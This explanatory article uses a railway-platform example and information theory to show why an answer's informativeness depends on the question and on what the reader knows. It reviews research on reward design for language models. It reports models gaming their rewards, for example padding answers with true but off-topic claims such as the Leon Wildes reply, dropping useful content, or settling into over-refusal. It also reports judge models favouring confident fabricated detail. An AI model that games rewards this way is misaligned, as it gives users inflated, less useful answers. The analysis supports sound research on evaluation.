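# Why the informativeness of an answer depends on the question and on what the reader already knows

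## What it means for an answer to inform a reader

The informativeness of an answer is how much it helps a particular reader resolve a particular question. It depends on the reader as well as the text, because a sentence that settles the question for one reader may add nothing to what another already knows.

The idea matters in practice to developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models on numerical scores, and they want the scores to favour informative answers over merely long ones. The scores in common use are length, number of correct claims, and level of detail. These are global measures, which a program can compute without considering what the question calls for or what the reader knows. Critics object that global measures encourage padding, which is content that lengthens an answer but adds nothing the reader can use for the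 question.

### How a reward trains a language model

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. At that stage it does not really answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then adds scraps of unrelated web text. Later training turns such a model into an assistant. Part of that training uses a reward, which is a number that the training procedure assigns to an answer and trains the model to increase.

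In each round of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, and a scoring program gives each one a number. The training algorithm then adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable and answers like the low-scoring ones less so. A widely used algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each answer's score with the average of its group. Suppose four answers earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. The average is 0.7, so the algorithm makes the first answer more probable because it scored 0.2 above average, makes the last less probable because it scored 0.2 below, and makes no adjustment for the other two. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) sampled four answers per question in this way.

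A model can therefore lose any quality the scoring program does not measure without lowering its reward. Lambert calls the reward signal that developers derive from human preferences "at best a proxy objective".

### Why a reward for accuracy alone shortens answers

Suppose a developer who wants fewer false statements scores answers with a program that splits each answer into single claims and looks for evidence for each claim. A claim is supported if the program finds evidence for it, and an answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that are supported.

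An answer has perfect precision if all its claims are correct, whether it makes one claim or fifty. Chen and colleagues point out that the one-claim answer is much easier to produce. If a model gets each claim right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a one-claim answer is free of error 95% of the time and a fifty-claim answer about 8% of the time. Rewarding only error-free answers therefore strongly favours short ones. A reward equal to precision favours them less, because length alone does not lower the expected score, but the model still gains by cutting any claim it is less sure of than the rest.

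Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, trained two small open models on the strict version, with a reward of 1 if every factual sentence had support and 0 otherwise. The share of fully supported answers rose from 21% to 41% for Qwen3-4B and from 21% to 51% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. But the average number of factual sentences per answer fell from 16.0 to 11.7 for Qwen and from 19.4 to 8.6 for DeepSeek, even though the researchers penalised extremely short answers. They had added this penalty after the DeepSeek model's answers shrank within a few training steps in early runs.

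To check whether the shorter answers had lost only false sentences, which would be harmless, the researchers compared them with a rubric, a checklist of the points a good answer to each question should cover. Average coverage fell from 0.46 to 0.33 for the Qwen model and from 0.36 to 0.16 for the DeepSeek model, so the answers had lost useful content too. Coverage fell on all four test sets for DeepSeek but on only two for Qwen.

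*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes overly brief or uninformative answers as a common failure in its experiments. On questions about a supplied document, Qwen3-4B's claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2, while the share of answers without an error rose from 47% to 79%. The reward they define already included a penalty for low information density.

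Training for accuracy alone strongly tends to shorten answers, but there are exceptions. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on precision alone, the number of supported claims per answer rose from 23.5 to 30.0. Their formula may be part of the reason. It divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so a single correct claim scores 1/2 and fifty correct claims score 50/51, which modestly rewards saying more. However, a judging model preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 43.5% of the time, and the researchers suspect that some of the added facts had little to do with the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports a re-run of the method on a reduced budget. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on a set of general factual requests, roughly a tenth of the published gains, and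 the level of detail fell. Whether training on precision alone adds or removes detail seems to depend on the formula and the amount of training.

It is also a tendency of accuracy rewards that penalise unsupported claims. Marking answers only as right or wrong has the opposite effect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that guessing can only help if a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of scoring if it guesses a random date, and no chance if it admits ignorance.

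When "I don't know" earns more than a wrong answer, training can favor refusing over guessing. For short questions, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. If a model answers a hard question wrongly three times and refuses once, the group's average reward is 0.025. Only the refusal scores above that average, so GRPO makes refusing more likely. *KARL* (2026), a study of short factual questions, uses the term "abstention trap" for when a model settles into refusing early in training, before it has found the correct answers. The trap is avoidable, since both models that Wang and colleagues trained on their reward ended up answering more trivia questions correctly than before.

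Developers who want answers to be informative as well as accurate therefore add a second term to the reward, meant to measure informativeness. Chen and colleagues tested a term that grows with the number of supported claims, and Wang and colleagues, in their 2026 experiments, used one based on how much of the rubric an answer covers. Choosing between such terms requires an account of what it means to inform someone.

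### A traveller and four platforms

A traveller at a station with four platforms asks which one the train leaves from and gets the correct answer, "Platform 2". Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s to study telecommunication, provides a way to quantify how much the traveller learns from this answer.

The traveller's prior is the set of probabilities they give to the possible answers before reading, written p(x) for each platform x. A traveller with no idea gives each platform the same probability:

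p(1) = p(2) = p(3) = p(4) = 1/4

The posterior is the set of probabilities after reading a message m. Bayes' rule gives it:

p(x | m) = p(m | x) · p(x) / p(m)

A traveller who trusts the station's answers gives the message "Platform 2" a probability of 1 if the train leaves from platform 2 and 0 otherwise. The message's overall probability is 1/4, so the posterior for platform 2 is 1 × 1/4 ÷ 1/4 = 1, and the posterior for every other platform is 0.

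Entropy measures how uncertain a set of probabilities leaves someone:

H = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

When four platforms are equally likely, the entropy before the answer is 4 × (1/4 × 2) = 2 bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely options, so two yes-or-no questions are enough to find the platform (for example, "Is it 1 or 2?" and, if so, "Is it 2?"). After the answer, the entropy is 0.

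Surprisal belongs to the message. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the message had before the traveller read it, and it is high for unexpected messages:

s(m) = −log₂ p(m)

For "Platform 2" that is −log₂(1/4), again 2 bits.

Information gain is the change that reading the message makes, and the term has two meanings. It can be the fall in the reader's uncertainty:

H(before) − H(after) = 2 − 0 = 2 bits

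Or it can be the rise in the probability the reader gives to the true answer, on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ p(truth | m) − log₂ p(truth) = 0 − (−2) = 2 bits

Two other travellers read the same two words. One has already worked out that the train leaves from platform 1 or 2, and the other has seen the departure board.

| Traveller | Prior for platforms 1, 2, 3, 4 | Entropy before | Surprisal of "Platform 2" | Information gain |
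|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no idea | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Knows it is 1 or 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Already knows | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The same arithmetic applies to each sentence within an answer. If the first traveller reads "It's platform 1 or 2" and then "It's platform 2", each sentence removes one bit of uncertainty. A third sentence repeating the platform removes none. A statement's marginal information is what it adds to what the reader already knows, including what earlier parts of the answer have said. An answer might also mention that the station has a café. A checker could find good evidence for that claim, but it does not change the platform probabilities. A filler claim is a supported claim that, like this one, does not address the question.

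The measures agree in every row of the table because each traveller treats the remaining options as equally likely. They differ when the prior is uneven. Suppose a commuter gives platform 2 a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1. The commuter's entropy is 1.36 bits, and "Platform 2" removes all of it. But the surprisal of the message is only 0.51 bits, and so is the rise in the log-probability of the truth, because the commuter more or less expected that answer. The two kinds of information gain differ most when the answer is false. A trusting traveller who wrongly reads "Platform 3" has no uncertainty left but gives the right platform a probability of zero.

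### Grice's maxim, and the positions in dispute

Philosophers of language had a similar, non-mathematical idea. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats conversation as a cooperative activity with a purpose and sets out maxims that speakers normally expect one another to follow. His maxim of quantity is to say as much as is required "for the current purposes of the exchange", and no more. He compares this to helping someone mend a car. If the job needs four screws at this point, the helper should hand over four, not two or six. The right amount of information therefore depends on the purpose of the exchange.

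Grice is less sure of the second half, the rule against saying too much. He allows that doing so might only waste time, and that a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already rule it out. But extra detail can also raise side issues, and hearers may look for a point in it that isn't there. He also notes that a speaker often cannot tell how the hearer will use a piece of information, which supports fuller answers. If a detail would let the hearer settle many further questions unaided, there is a presumption in favour of including it. For example, the traveller who asks about the platform may well want to know that the train is late.

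Grice's maxims can also conflict, and one of his examples has the same structure as the training problem. Someone planning a holiday asks where a friend lives, and the reply is "Somewhere in the South of France". The questioner needs more information than this, but the speaker doesn't have the evidence to be more precise. Training that rewards only accuracy encourages answers that stay within the evidence, but doesn't encourage them to be informative enough.

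The terms that developers add to restore the second demand do not always match the maxim. In Wang and colleagues' 2025 reward, a judging model gives the full information-density penalty to an answer that sufficiently answers the question "with no extra details". Under this rule, "Platform 2" would score worst, even though by Grice's standard it is exactly right for the traveller who asked. But the researchers wrote the rule for long, open-ended questions, where people often want more than a bare sufficient answer.

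People disagree about how a reward should measure informativeness. One view is that informativeness is a property of the answer alone, so a global measure such as the number of supported claims captures it well enough. The opposing view is that information is useful for what it adds, so a score has to account for both the question and what the reader already knows. Defenders of rubrics accept that the question matters, so they write a separate checklist for each one, but they see no need to model the individual reader.

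## The view that informativeness can be scored from the answer alone

The simplest score of this kind is length, measured by counting words. But a model can lengthen an answer by making things up, so Chen and colleagues measured detail by counting supported claims instead.

### How a program counts claims

Chen and colleagues used a program called VeriScore, in which a language model lists each verifiable claim in an answer and skips things like opinions. "Platform 2 is next to the café, which opened in 1998" would yield two claims, one about the platform's location and one about the café's age. The program runs a web search for each claim, and a language model classifies the claim as supported or unsupported by the results. The answer's level of detail is F, the number of supported claims, and its factual precision is F/T, where T is the total number of claims.

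F has no upper limit, so some researchers prefer a score that levels off. They choose a number K of supported claims that counts as enough, and combine precision with a measure of how close the answer comes to K:

recall = min(1, F/K)

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with 30 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.5. If K is 20, its recall is 0.75 and its F1@K is 0.6. If K is 15, the same answer has a recall of 1 and an F1@K of 0.67. VeriScore's developers set K to the median number of claims in the answers to a given test. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports that computing that median from a different group of models changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. K is also the same for every question in a test, whether the question needs two facts or fifty.

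Two of the same researchers checked VeriScore by labelling 300 claims by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. So a claim that passes is usually sound, but F probably undercounts the true claims in an answer. The step that splits answers into claims is less stable, since two runs over the same answers produced identical lists less than half the time.

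SAFE, a claim counter that predates VeriScore, takes the question into account by discarding claims irrelevant to what the user asked. VeriScore's developers objected that this step also removed many claims worth checking, and they left it out of their program. VeriScore therefore counts the café's opening date in full, even when a traveller only wanted to know the platform.

### The case for scoring the answer alone

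The main argument for these scores is practical. A developer scoring thousands of training answers seldom knows who will read them, and counting claims doesn't require that knowledge. Anyone who doubts a score can check the list of claims and the evidence for each. Scoring can also be fast enough for training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, though they needed 32 high-end processors. They cite an estimate of $4 per answer for checking by hand.

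Counting claims also offsets a model's incentive to say little when it is rewarded for accuracy. If supported claims add to the reward, a model that knows ten relevant facts scores higher by giving all ten. Saying too much may also do less harm than saying too little, since a reader can skip an unnecessary sentence but can't get omitted information from the answer.

Longer answers are also often better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 737 legal questions that call for written answers. Judging models scored each answer mainly on how well its facts matched an expert's reference answer. Average length ranged from 72 words for Qwen2.5 72B to 150 for Claude Opus 4.5, and the models that wrote more tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The researchers attribute this to stronger models writing more and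 to the scoring method giving credit for the additional correct content.

However, that correlation compares one model with another. Across the 11,055 individual answers, the correlation between length and correctness was only 0.21, so the length ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the correctness ranking. Even this figure mixes different kinds of question: answers to open-ended legal problems averaged 308 words and scored 0.475 on average, while answers to narrower questions averaged 91 words and scored 0.364. Neither correlation isolates the comparison that matters in GRPO training, between answers by the same model to the same question.

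The benchmark also contains questions for which a long answer is not much use. Seven of the ten hardest written questions asked for one exact fact, such as which magistrate wrote a ruling or which article of a statute applies. On the simplest of the narrower questions, the models wrote denser prose than the experts did. The models averaged 42.8 and the experts 52.5 on a readability scale where higher means easier.

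A better argument for detail is about how specific an answer is. Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, point out that "the United States", "Honolulu" and "Kapiolani Medical Center" all correctly answer the question of where Barack Obama was born. They suspect that a model often knows the specific answer but gives the vague one because "Barack Obama" and "the United States" appear together more often in its training text. An accuracy reward doesn't correct this, because it gives all three answers full marks.

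Their reward encourages specific answers without encouraging wild guesses. It arranges the correct answers to each question in levels, with the most specific at level 1. An answer at level j earns 1/√j, an admission of ignorance earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1. If the three birthplace answers occupy levels 1 to 3, the hospital earns 1, the city 0.71 and the country 0.58. Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to the country and p to the hospital. Naming the hospital earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 0.58 for naming the country only if p is above about 0.79.

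The method seems to work by its own measures. After training, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a test that grades specificity rose from 53.4 to 64.2, and its accuracy on the same test rose from 61.1 to 74.8. On trivia questions from another test, the share of attempted answers that were right rose from 53.5% to 70.1%, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 53.5% to 47.2% because it declined to answer more often. When the researchers examined 200 of a trained model's mistakes, they also found that 13% were significantly longer than the original model's answers. They suspect the model had learned to treat longer answers as more informative.

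*InFact* only partly supports scoring the answer alone, because someone has to rank the correct answers separately for each question. A remark about the station café would get no reward under this scheme. But the reward doesn't depend on the reader. It ranks the hospital above the country for everyone, including someone who only wants to know whether Obama was born in the United States and could therefore be president. That reader loses little if the answer names the hospital, the city and the country together, but doesn't need the first two. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption in a footnote, saying that they prefer the most informative correct answer unless stated otherwise and that other users or applications may need something else.

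### What models did when developers rewarded detail

Chen and colleagues, who work mostly at Meta, tested a detail reward directly. Their full formula for the reward R is:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · W

The first term is close to factual precision. The second grows with the number of supported claims. W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to a reference answer from a model without this training, and 0 otherwise. The researchers set the weights λ and μ to control how heavily detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format always gets −1.

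Because of the logarithm, each further claim adds less value than the last. With natural logarithms, the eleventh supported claim adds 0.087 × λ and the fifty-first adds 0.019 × λ. But the added value never reaches zero, and a claim that answers the question adds as much as one that doesn't.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's, so 50% means no change in overall quality.

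| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low detail weight | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
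| All three, high detail weight | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail term to precision produced the best precision in the table and eight more supported claims per answer, so this model beat the one trained on precision alone on global measures of accuracy and detail. Yet GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues read the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

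The most extreme example comes from one of their early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and offered to explain immigration law instead. It then listed many correct facts about it. The answer scored very well on both precision and detail, though only its first sentence was about Wildes.

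Padding raises the precision score because it makes errors a smaller share of the answer. Suppose a model writes twelve claims about a person and eight have support. The first term of the reward is 8/13, or 0.62. If the model adds twenty textbook facts that it is sure of, the four errors remain, but the term rises to 28/33, or 0.85. This happens even when λ is zero, which may be why the model trained on precision alone also fell below a 50% win rate.

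At a weight of 0.01, the detail term adds only about 0.002 to the reward when the number of supported claims rises from 30.0 to 38.3. This incentive is so weak that some of the difference between the two models may be chance variation between training runs. At a weight of 0.1, the incentive is ten times stronger. The model trained at that weight made 88% more supported claims than before training, and its win rate fell below 50% even though the reward included the relevance term.

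Replacing the detail term with the relevance term gave the highest win rate, 54.4%, and the model still made 23% more supported claims than before training. Chen and colleagues chose this version, with λ set to zero, as their main model. They also consider the version with all three terms and a low detail weight a reasonable choice for people who want more background. It made 13% more supported claims than their main model, but its precision was one point lower and its win rate was slightly lower.

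These results count against scoring the answer alone, because the term that helped requires a judge to compare two answers to a particular question. However, the win rate somewhat favours that term, because the term rewards a model for winning comparisons and the win rate measures how often it wins them. The researchers used a different and much stronger judge for the final test than for training, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned one judge's quirks. They had no human readers rate the answers.

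A relevance term doesn't necessarily stop padding from raising the reward either. In the example above, twenty filler claims raise the first term by 0.23, while losing the comparison with the reference answer removes at most 0.1. The reduced-budget re-run in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* provides evidence that this happens in practice. The researchers used a language model to label supported claims in biographies that didn't address the request. The average reward rose with the number of these filler claims, both in a run with the relevance term and in one without it. The judge preferred the trained model's answer about a third of the time, so the relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

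The training clearly created an incentive to pad, but it is less clear that it made the model pad more. About 36% of the re-trained model's biographies contained filler, a similar share to the other methods that gave long answers. The researchers counted an average of about 1.4 filler claims per biography from the untrained model and 1.1 from the re-trained one. On general factual requests, the averages were 4.0 and 4.4. The run was only about a tenth as long as the original, so a longer one might have produced more padding. The labels also overstate the amount of filler, since a hand check found that only 55% of the claims the labelling model had marked as irrelevant were in fact irrelevant.

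VeriScore counts supported claims even when they repeat one another, so a model can also raise its score by saying the same thing twice. The same problem arises when an answer repeats facts that the user supplied. If a traveller mentions that they are catching the 10:15 to York, an answer confirming that there is a 10:15 to York contains a claim that a checker could easily support, but the traveller learns nothing from it. A program that is given only the answer can't detect this, because the traveller mentioned the train in the question.

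Wang and colleagues tried to counter the overly brief answers in their 2025 experiments by dividing the number of claims in the new answer by the number in the untrained model's answer, which gave a score between 0 and 1. Unlike Chen and colleagues' detail term, this ratio counts a claim whether or not it has support. It made answers longer late in training, but of the penalties they compared, it gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests of long answers, one based on supplied documents and two on general knowledge.

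They also tried a bonus for answers that a judge preferred to the untrained model's based on density of information, without comparing accuracy. This barely raised the number of claims. The researchers guess that the untrained model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones. In these two sets of experiments, answers had more irrelevant material when only supported claims were counted and more mistakes when all claims were counted.

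### Whether correcting for length solves the problem

Defenders of global measures can reply that the trouble comes from accidentally rewarding length, which developers can correct. The simplest correction is to subtract a fixed amount for each word. A more elaborate one is to estimate the average score of answers of a given length and reward an answer only for exceeding that average. When the score comes from comparing two answers, developers can instead compare answers of similar length, or estimate which answer would have won if the lengths had been equal.

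There is a good reason to charge for words, since every word takes time to read. The difficulty is that useful detail and padding take the same time. Compare three replies to the traveller who asks about the platform:

- "It's platform 2."
- "It's platform 2, but it leaves forty minutes late today."
- "It's platform 2, and the station café serves coffee today."

The first reply has three words and one claim. The other two each have ten words and two claims. If each claim adds 1 point and each word subtracts c, the first reply scores 1 − 3c and the others each score 2 − 10c. Both long replies therefore score higher than the short one when c is less than 1/7, and lower when c is more than 1/7. No value of c ranks the reply that mentions the delay above the short reply and the one that mentions coffee below it, which is the order most travellers would want. Any other correction that depends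 only on length has the same problem, because the two long replies are equally long.

The correction for length works if the underlying score already distinguishes the two replies. Suppose a judge gives 2 points to the reply that mentions the delay and 1.1 to the one that mentions the coffee. Subtracting 0.05 per word then leaves the short reply with 0.85, the delay reply with 1.5 and the coffee reply with 0.6. But the judge distinguished the replies by considering the question, and the length penalty only removed a small bonus that the padding would otherwise have kept.

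Chen and colleagues used a length correction of this sort in their experiments. Besides their main method, they tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. They chose pairs in which one answer was clearly more precise and the lengths differed by no more than about 10%. They explain that without this limit, the more precise answer would usually be the shorter one and the model would learn to be brief. The trained model reached 67.8% precision with slightly more supported claims than before training, so the limit seems to have kept its answers from getting shorter. But GPT-4o preferred its answers to the untrained model's only 37.8% of the time.

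Correcting a benchmark score for length can also show that length does not explain a low score. AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares answers to everyday requests, has a length-controlled version that estimates the win rate at equal length. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reports both versions for FLAME, a method that trains models on preferences for more factual answers. The correction raised FLAME's win rate against ordinary training only from 37.7% to 38.6%, so the length of its answers accounted for little of its low score.

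Judges can also prefer answers that look more informative, which can be mistaken for a preference for length. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied models that compare two answers to a question about an image. They asked GPT-4o, without showing it the image, to pick the answer in each pair that looked more informative, meaning the one with more explanation, context and detail. They measured how often each judge agreed with human annotators, separately for pairs where the humans preferred the richer answer and pairs where they preferred the plainer one.

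GPT-4o, as the judge, agreed with the human annotators 85.3% of the time in the first group and 26.3% in the second. In one pair, the question was what a park was called, and the image didn't show the name. The annotators preferred the answer that admitted this, but GPT-4o preferred the one that gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, GPT-4o correctly answered that the name couldn't be determined.

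Richer answers are usually longer, so Zou and colleagues repeated the measurement on pairs of answers of nearly equal length. The gap shrank for all four judges they tested this way, but it remained between 26 and 45.5 points across two benchmarks. A developer who corrected these judges for length would therefore still reward answers for looking informative. The gap may come partly from the judges' instructions, which commonly ask them explicitly to consider depth and level of detail.

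Judges that read only text may behave differently. The judges in this study made little use of the images, and when the researchers removed them, GPT-4o's overall accuracy on one benchmark fell by only one point. A judge that ignores the image has little except the wording of the answers to judge by. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o judged text alone and marked down the models that had added general background. A judge may notice an off-topic fact about immigration law more easily than a false detail about a park that is stated confidently.

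Zou and colleagues also tried a remedy that doesn't change the answers' length. The judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a single reference, then compares the original answers with that reference. GPT-4o's agreement with the human annotators rose from 66.5% to 75.8%, and the gap between the two groups fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points. Equalising the lengths had reduced the gap to 44.6 points on the same benchmark, so each approach removed only about a quarter of the bias.

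## The view that informativeness depends on the question and the reader

Two replies can match in length and number of claims and still differ in usefulness, as the replies about the late train and the café's coffee do. Their usefulness depends on what the traveller asked and already knows. Philosophers, linguists and researchers in document search have built theories of information around this dependence. Their work supports the conclusion that no score computed from the text alone, such as a count of claims, can be right for every question and every reader.

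### Information as the ruling out of possibilities

In the 1970s, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker described conversation as a way of narrowing down how things might be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatics*, the common ground is whatever the speakers jointly take for granted, and the context set is every possible situation in which all of it is true. When the hearers accept an assertion, its content joins the common ground, and the situations in which it is false drop out of the context set. Before anyone mentions the platform, the traveller's context set includes situations with each of the four platforms. "It's platform 1 or 2" rules out two of the platforms, and repeating it rules out none. The repetition breaks a rule in Stalnaker's paper *Assertion* (1978) that an assertion should be true in some of the remaining situations but not in all of them.

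Common ground can differ from what the reader knows. If a traveller has privately worked out that the train leaves from platform 1 or 2, the assertion "It's platform 1 or 2" still satisfies Stalnaker's rule, but the traveller learns nothing about the platform from it.

*On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers* (Groenendijk and Stokhof, 1984) presents a linguistic theory that takes into account the question as well as the questioner's information. It treats a question as a partition, which divides all the possibilities into groups that do not overlap, one for each complete answer. "Which platform?" divides the possibilities into four groups, and "Is it platform 2?" divides them into two. A message is a complete answer if it leaves only one group open for the questioner, and a partial answer if it rules out at least one group but leaves several. A message can also be informative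 without being an answer at all, like the filler claim about the café.

The same message can be an answer for one person and not for another. "It's the platform next to the café" tells a commuter who knows the station which platform to use, but it doesn't help a stranger who doesn't know where the café is. Groenendijk and Stokhof conclude that whether something counts as an answer depends essentially on what the questioner already knows, and can't be determined from the meaning of the question alone.

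They also rank true answers. One answer is better than another if it rules out all the groups that the other rules out and at least one more. If both rule out the same groups, the one with less additional content is better. "Platform 2" therefore ranks above "Platform 2, and the café serves coffee", which gives Grice's rule against saying too much a precise form. But the ranking follows the question rather literally, so it also puts "Platform 2" above "Platform 2, but it leaves forty minutes late", because the traveller asked only about the platform.

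Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's book *Relevance* (1986) avoids this problem by looking at what hearers can do with a piece of information. On their account, information is relevant to someone if it combines with what they already believe to produce a new conclusion, or if it strengthens or overturns an existing belief. Its relevance increases with the size of these effects and decreases with the effort needed to process it. A traveller who hears about the delay can conclude that there is no need to run, and the café's coffee may then become relevant too.

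### Two statements that no fixed score can rank

Suppose the train leaves from platform 2, and consider two replies:

- E: "It's an even-numbered platform."
- L: "It's platform 1 or 2."

Both are true, each makes one claim, and they are about equally long. If E read "It's platform 2 or 4" instead, they would have the same number of words.

Two travellers ask which platform the train leaves from. One already knows it is 1 or 2. For this traveller, E rules out platform 1 and so provides 1 bit of information, while L provides none. For the other, who already knows it is 2 or 4, L provides 1 bit and E provides none.

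A program that scores only the text must give E the same score for both travellers, and likewise L. But E should rank above L for the traveller who knows it is 1 or 2, and below L for the traveller who knows it is 2 or 4. The program therefore ranks the replies wrongly for at least one traveller, and for both if it scores them equally. This is true whatever the program measures in the text, including claim counts, levels of detail and any measure invented later. Showing the program the question doesn't help here either, because both travellers ask the same thing.

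The ranking can also reverse when the reader stays the same and the question changes. Suppose a traveller thinks all four platforms are equally likely. If they want to know whether the train leaves from platforms 1–2 or 3–4, L answers the question. E leaves platforms 2 and 4, one from each pair, so the two pairs remain equally likely. If they want to know whether the platform number is odd or even, E answers the question and L doesn't help. A program could rank the replies correctly in both cases if it were given the question, but not from the text of the replies alone.

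A defender of global measures might reply that E and L are both poor answers, and that "Platform 2" is at least as good as either for everyone. This is a fair point about stations, where a complete answer takes two words, but it is harder to apply to a question with a long answer. Goldstein and Carbonell, in *Summarization* (1998), describe a doctor who wants to know how a course of chemotherapy affects elderly women. The relevant passage is on pages 211 and 212 of a 300-page clinical study, and the abstract gives no hint of it. Someone else might need a completely different summary of the same study. No answer of readable length can contain all 300 pages, so the writer has to choose what to leave out, and the right choice differs between the two readers.

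### Why claims do not add up

A program that counts claims by adding up points for each one assumes that a claim has a value of its own. E and L show why this is wrong. The table gives the fall in uncertainty about four questions for a traveller who initially thinks all four platforms are equally likely.

| Question | E alone | L alone | E and L together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which platform is it? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |
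| Is it 1–2 or 3–4? | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Is it odd or even? | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Is it one of the middle platforms, 2 and 3? | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A traveller with a pushchair might ask the last question if only the middle platforms have a lift. E leaves platforms 2 and 4 possible, and L leaves platforms 1 and 2. Each reply leaves one platform with a lift and one without, so neither changes the odds on its own. Together they leave only platform 2, which has a lift. A program that checked each claim separately for relevance would discard both, and the traveller would get no answer.

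The traveller gains the whole bit from whichever of L and E they read second. So the amount of information in E depends on what precedes it, even for a fixed reader and question, although the total for the pair doesn't depend on the order. Two claims can also provide less information together than the sum of what each provides alone. "It's platform 1 or 2" and "It isn't platform 3 or 4" each provide 1 bit about the platform when read alone, but they provide only 1 bit together.

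Groenendijk and Stokhof discuss a related case they call an indirect answer. Suppose a traveller asks whether the train leaves from platform 2 and hears "If it's the stopping train, it's platform 2." Both yes and no remain possible, so by their definition this isn't even a partial answer. But the traveller can now ask a passer-by whether it's the stopping train, and a yes would settle the original question. The passer-by may know whether it's the stopping train without knowing the platform.

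Giving credit for this kind of help is difficult because almost any statement could qualify. "The café serves coffee" would tell the questioner which platform it is when combined with "If the café serves coffee, it's platform 2". Groenendijk and Stokhof rule such cases out by requiring that the questioner could hope to find someone who can answer the new question but not the original one. The café example fails their requirement because nobody could confirm that conditional without already knowing the platform. Groenendijk and Stokhof don't give a full formal treatment, which would have to represent what people know about one another's knowledge. A developer who wanted to reward claims for what they might contribute in combination would face the same difficulty.

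Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, provide some evidence of how much claims overlap in ordinary writing. They used 402 persuasive student essays in which annotators had marked each claim and its supporting premises. They measured, in bits per token, how much better a language model could predict a claim's wording when it was given the premises. A token is a word or part of a word.

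For 325 claims with exactly two premises, the researchers split the improvement into redundancy (information that both premises provide), unique information (which only one provides) and synergy (which the model gets only from having both). One essay claimed that dancing is important in every culture, and its two premises, both about the cultural role of dancing, had a redundancy of 3.76. Two premises for the claim that "keeping our pace higher is important" had no redundancy and a synergy of 2.61. Across all the claims, redundancy averaged 0.63, the unique information from each premise about 0.2, and synergy 0.32. Redundancy averaged only 0.12 when the researchers paired claims with premises at random, which means that much of the overlap comes from premises on the same subject repeating each other.

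On average, two premises together provided 0.34 bits per token less than the sum of what each provided alone, and they exceeded the sum for only 32% of claims. Goodall and colleagues describe the positive synergy as showing that two premises together predict more than this sum, but their definition doesn't support that reading. It sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two separate contributions, whether or not the premises overlap. Under this definition, E and L would have 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy for the question "Which platform?", although the two statements don't overlap and their contributions add up.

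The shortfall grew to 0.87 for claims with three premises and 1.41 for those with four. The information per premise fell from 0.73 with two premises to 0.57 with three and 0.48 with four, so the total still rose, from about 1.5 to 1.9. These figures come from different claims, so they don't directly show what happens when a writer adds a premise to a given argument. They also measure how well a language model predicts the wording of a claim, and a reader might learn more or less than the model does. But they suggest that statements supporting the same point often overlap, and that a program giving each one equal credit would tend to overvalue the later ones.

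### Documents the reader has already seen

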